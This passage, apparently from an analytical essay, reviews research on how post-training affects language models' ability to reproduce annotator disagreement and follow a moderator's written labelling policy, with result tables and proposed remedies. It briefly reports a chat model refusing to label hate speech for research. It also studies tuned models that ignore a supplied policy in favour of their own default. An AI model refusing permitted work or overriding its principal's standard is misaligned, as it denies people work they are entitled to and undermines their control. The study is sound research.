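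The clearest differences appeared on items with strong disagreement, where the minority was between a third and a half of the annotators. Step-by-step prompting brought the chat models closer to the annotators in 70% of comparisons. The reasoning models were closer than the chat models in only 18%, and longer thinking rarely helped most of them. On randomly chosen items, many of which people agree about, the reasoning models were closer than the chat models 62% of the time. One possible explanation for both results is that the reasoning models concentrate their predictions on fewer labels, which brings them closer to the annotators when people agree and takes them further away when people disagree.

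Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases where DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek's chat model V3 gave very different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's response focused on the guidelines and implied that every annotator would apply them the same way, whereas V3's response took account of people with different backgrounds.

The averages show a smaller difference than the 18% figure. The table gives the mean distance from the annotators on the high-disagreement items, across the five model sizes and without worked examples.

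| Task | Chat model, direct | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Hate speech | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Positive emotion | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Negative emotion | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

On all five tasks, the reasoning models did worse than chat models prompted to reason, but on four they did better than chat models that answered directly. A program that answered "50%" every time would be off by at most 0.17, less than any figure in the table, because the minority's share on these items is always between a third and a half. A model that hedges on every post would therefore do well on this test, even if it can't tell which posts are contested.

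The comparison doesn't isolate RLVR either. Only the largest reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, learned through RLVR directly. The other four are "distilled" models, which learned by imitating R1's written answers, a form of SFT. The smallest "RLHF" model was a version of Tülu 3, whose training ends with RLVR. Ni and colleagues chose it because Meta's chat model of that size refused to label hate speech. They tested no base models, so their results can't show whether the chat models became better or worse at predicting disagreement after pretraining.

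In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four small tuned models on four content-moderation datasets. They estimated each model's uncertainty by comparing its predictions with a small set of human-labelled examples. Uncertainty rose as annotators disagreed more, as a moderator would want. But the larger models (7 or 8 billion parameters) were more confident than the smaller ones in "ghost predictions", labels that no annotator had chosen for that text. A moderator who sends only uncertain labels to people could therefore miss some of these predictions. This study didn't include base models either, so the pattern may come from pretraining.

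### How far choices resemble labels

Shapira and colleagues compared base models with aligned models and found that base models predicted people's decisions better in games of several rounds but worse in one-shot games and lotteries. When both versions received identical prompts, base models still won about five comparisons in the multi-round games for every one they lost, so their advantage there did not come only from the prompt format.

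That advantage does not show that base models are better at imitating annotators. The method resembles labelling, since the researchers compared the probabilities of permitted answers, but the task is different. A player in the tenth round of a bargaining game is reacting to what the other player did in the first nine, while an annotator usually judges each post on its own.

Even within the long games, aligned models did better in the first round, before there was any history. In bargaining, they won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round but lost by 4 to 82 from the second round onwards. Labelling a single post looks more like the first round than the later ones. The one-shot games and lotteries are also closer to label distributions because many people answered each problem and the models had to predict the share who chose each option, whereas in the long games they had to predict one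 person's decision at a time. On this evidence, aligned models might be the better choice for predicting how annotators divide.

But the measure was correlation, which ignores overconfidence. If people choose an option 60%, 50% and 40% of the time in three lotteries and a model predicts 99%, 50% and 1%, the correlation is perfect even though the predictions are off by an average of 26 percentage points. An aligned model could come out ahead on correlation and still do badly on Sorensen and colleagues' divergence measure. Labelling is also a different task, because labellers judge a text, while players and gamblers choose for themselves. I would treat these results as a warning that the answer depends on the task, and use the survey results to estimate the size of the distortion.

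### Labelling by a supplied standard

A moderator with a written policy needs the model to apply it even where it conflicts with the model's usual labels. This requires what Sorensen and colleagues call in-context steerability, meaning that information in the prompt can override what the model would otherwise have predicted. They distinguish this from using examples to bring out a skill the model already has, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones.

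Their tests cover more than 90 tasks, many of which require the model to predict one person's answers from that person's earlier ones. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, and raised it in 7. Two of the 7 gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, a task close to what developers train chat models on. On eight tests of general ability, run in the same way, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So the tuned models could still learn from examples in the prompt, but had more trouble when the examples conflicted with the answers they would otherwise give.

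Tuning damages the probabilities more than the labels, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the damage. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy at predicting individual answers fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% with tuning. But its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, meaning the typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning makes models favour certain answers so strongly that examples in the prompt can't easily change them, or that developers train too much on tasks with one right answer. Their comparisons can't test either explanation because the tuned models went through all the parts of tuning together.

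### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues took 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite values. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six such contrasts, such as individual choice versus loyalty to a group. They trained one copy of a model towards each side of each contrast, for a total of 12 runs. They then tested the copies on questions kept out of training, including all the questions about work and family.

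They measured three things:

- Default: how often the model chooses the trained side when the prompt mentions no values.
- Steerability: how often it follows instructions to answer by either side's principle. A question counts only if the model follows both instructions.
- Recognition: how often it can tell which answer fits a stated principle, again for both sides.

A question counts only if the model succeeds in both directions, so a model that guesses at random between two answers scores 25% on steerability and recognition, while one that always gives the trained answer scores zero.

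The table gives the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the 12 runs. The last column gives the results for an attempted repair. For the last two rows, the model answered in its own words and GPT-5.6-Luna scored the answer from 1 to 7. In the default row, 4 means the answer is balanced and 7 means it is fully on the trained side. In the steering row, 7 means the answer fully follows the instruction.

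| Measure | Before | After SFT | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, trained side (%) | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Steerability (%) | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Recognition (%) | 76 | 11 | 94 |
| Written answers, default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Written answers, steering | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The training was meant to give the model a strong default, but it also had the unintended effect of making steerability collapse, even though the prompt said that the model must follow the principle without exception and that any other answer was wrong. Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 training steps. It was about as bad on work and family questions, which the model had never trained on. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 also became harder to steer.

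Training weakened the written answers less. When told to argue for the side it had been trained against, the fully trained model averaged 5.12, down from 6.28 but still on the requested side of the scale. A model can therefore refuse to pick an option it can still defend in prose, and labelling is unfortunately more like picking an option.

### The KL penalty and the length of training

SFT alone was enough to cause the loss. Dierking and colleagues also tried RLHF on Llama 3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, with KL penalties of different strengths. They define β so that a larger value weakens the penalty. Converted to the opposite convention, where a larger β strengthens it, their RLHF values run from 0.2 down to 0.001. The table gives the results when every preference favoured the trained side. Its last column is the share of probability the model gave to the two permitted answer letters, A and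 B.

| β | Default, trained side (%) | Probability on A or B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 57 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 69 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 0.36 |
| 0.005 | 96 | 0.29 |
| 0.002 | 86 | 0.41 |
| 0.001 | 92 | 0.41 |

The default behaves roughly as the formula for the best policy predicts. With a strong penalty, the models kept to whichever side they had favoured before training. By the time the penalty's strength, β, was reduced to 0.02, the value InstructGPT used, they favoured the trained side. In multiple-choice tests, steerability and recognition fell at every β, and fell faster when the penalty was weak.

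In written answers, steerability depended on the length of training, not on β. The run at β = 0.1 ended at 4.31 on the steering scale and the run at 0.001 at 5.38, so the more strongly penalised model was harder to steer. This may be because the researchers calculated the reward and the penalty over the two permitted answers only, instead of sampling text as PPO does. That objective doesn't constrain the rest of the model's probabilities, and the last column of the table suggests that they drifted, since the starting model had put more than 0.9 on the two answer letters. These runs are better evidence of the pressure that a one-sided reward creates than of how well an ordinary KL penalty would contain it.

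With DPO, the default moved almost completely to the trained side at every β. Steerability and recognition both stayed above 80% at β = 2, but both fell below 25% at β = 0.05. At least in this test, then, a model could have a firm default and still be steerable.

Dierking and colleagues also trained the RLHF reward models on divided preferences, by reversing the choice on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. Each question still had only one label, as most of InstructGPT's comparisons did. At β = 0.001, a 75:25 division produced a default of 93%, about the same as unanimous preferences, and a 55:45 division produced 70%. The reward models for the 75:25 division generalised from the majority and preferred its side on at least 83% of questions in every test set, so the minority's choices had nearly disappeared before the policy began to train.

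### Can't or won't?

A model that ignores a moderator's policy might understand the policy and override it, or might no longer be able to tell which label the policy requires. Dierking and colleagues found that in most cases where steering failed, recognition failed too. The recognition prompt gives a principle and two answers, asks which answer fits, and adds that the model's own preference is irrelevant. This is a classification task with a supplied standard, so recognition is arguably the more important measure for labelling. The recognition score fell from 76% to 11%.

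Further SFT on recognition questions only, with correct answers for both sides, helped the trained Llama models recover both recognition and steerability. Their default mostly stayed where the first training had put it. A small number of updates restored most of the ability, so the first training had evidently not erased it.

The repair may be only partial. The recognition and steering prompts use similar wording, so the model may have learned the format. Seven of the 12 repaired models put less than a fifth of their probability on the two letters, and in one run only 21% of the written answers were usable. One model's default also dropped to 35%.

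Lost recognition can't fully explain lost steerability. Before training, Llama followed both instructions on more questions than it recognised. A second experiment used political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans take opposite sides. SFT towards one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Training on recognition questions then raised steerability to 66%, so practice at recognising a standard does help a model to follow it.

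Developers don't train chat models on only one value, and Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to describe released models. Wang and Song found that current models do respond to a definition in the prompt. But Sorensen and colleagues found that tuned models are harder to steer, and Dierking and colleagues show that one-sided training alone can cause this, whether through SFT, RLHF or DPO.

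### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for the distribution. Ni and colleagues had models either state the percentage of annotators who would choose a label or give a label ten times. On high-disagreement items, the stated percentage was closer to the annotators' distribution in 98% of comparisons. Part of this advantage comes from the prompts, because the sampling prompt asked for the label that most annotators would choose. A model that answers this correctly every time will produce a 100:0 split even when annotators disagree. The sampled labels were better at predicting the majority label. Still, a moderator who wants a percentage should ask for one, and should ask a chat model to reason first.

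The percentages a language model states are only moderately informative about how much annotators disagree. On randomly chosen hate-speech posts, the best correlation between a language model's variance and the annotators' was 0.46. DeBERTa, a much smaller model that Ni and colleagues trained on 2,000 posts with several human labels each, reached 0.55. But the language models did better than DeBERTa on the high-disagreement hate-speech posts, and on the chatbot answers DeBERTa's variance had almost no correlation with the annotators'. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved the language models' results on hate speech but worsened them on chatbot answers. Finding out which method works on a given set of posts requires collecting several human labels for each post in a sample.

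In Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues train a base model on a task description followed by several outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's survey answers. The loss covers only the outputs and, as in pretraining, is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each output occurs. The model learns to use earlier outputs in the sequence to adjust to the person or source that produced them. This is SFT, which badly damaged steerability in Dierking and colleagues' experiment, but here the data contain many people's answers instead of one side's.

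Compared with base models, Spectrum Tuning brought the distribution closer to the real one in 10 of 21 comparisons, made no clear difference in 10 and made it worse in one. It also put more than 90% of the probability on permitted answers, which removes the base models' main weakness. Applying it to tuned models reduced their average divergence from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when it was applied to base models, so a model that has already been post-trained can still learn to give good label distributions. However, the resulting models perform only about as well as base models on general tests, below ordinary chat models, and often miss exact requirements such as "in five words". A moderator could use one as a specialised labeller, but only with access to an open model's weights.

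Dierking and colleagues propose changing the objective of RLHF itself. Their method, stance-distribution matching, lets a developer specify how often each view should appear and adds a penalty for departing from that target. If w is the weight of the new penalty, the best policy's odds between two labels are

odds = (ordinary RLHF odds)^(β/(β+w)) × (target odds)^(w/(β+w))

In the earlier example of a 60:40 vote, with an even starting model and β = 0.1, ordinary RLHF gives the majority's label 98% of the probability. With a target of 60:40 and w = 1, the formula gives it 68%. This figure never passes 69%, however small β becomes, so a weak KL penalty alone can't make the minority's label disappear.

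In practice the method is further from labelling than its formula suggests, because the team matched the target over all relevant prompts together to save on sampling. A model could therefore meet a 60:40 target by labelling 60% of posts hateful and 40% harmless, each with complete certainty, without representing disagreement about any one post. In the only two trial runs, divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67, as scored by the same model judge that supplied the training signal. The runs did not test whether the model remained steerable. Someone still has to choose the target, which for a label means knowing how people would divide between the possible labels.

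### The case for a consistent default

A moderator may not want a model that reproduces disagreement. Suppose annotators split 60:40 on each of a set of posts, with the majority calling it hateful. A model that labels every post hateful agrees with a randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time. A model that labels each post hateful with 60% probability agrees only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A moderator who followed its labels would also remove some posts and leave up others just like them, which is hard to justify to the people who wrote them.

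Xu and colleagues want datasets to preserve disagreement, but accept that some institutions need one decision. A court has to issue a single ruling, but it can publish the dissenting opinions beside it. A moderation system can similarly give a consistent label with an estimate of how many people would disagree, which the moderator can use to decide what to review. Dierking and colleagues likewise call a narrow default a useful fallback when the prompt gives no relevant context, as long as context can override it. An assistant may suggest recipes with meat by default, but should stop once the context shows that the user is vegan.

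For research, consistent labels can be misleading. If a social scientist wants to know what share of judgements would call these 1,000 posts hateful, the consistent labels give 100%, but the true answer is 60%. Consistency also disadvantages the same people each time, because the label follows the majority even when opinion is closely divided. Lai and colleagues report that the models they tested differed more from annotators in some demographic groups than in others, and suspect that the pretraining data is the cause.

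I think there is a strong case for a consistent default in individual decisions, but it doesn't justify a loss of steerability. In the DPO runs at β = 2, the model had a firm default and still mostly followed instructions. A moderator can test a finished model's steerability by having it label the same few hundred posts under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. If labels stay the same where the two policies require different ones, the model is applying its own standard.
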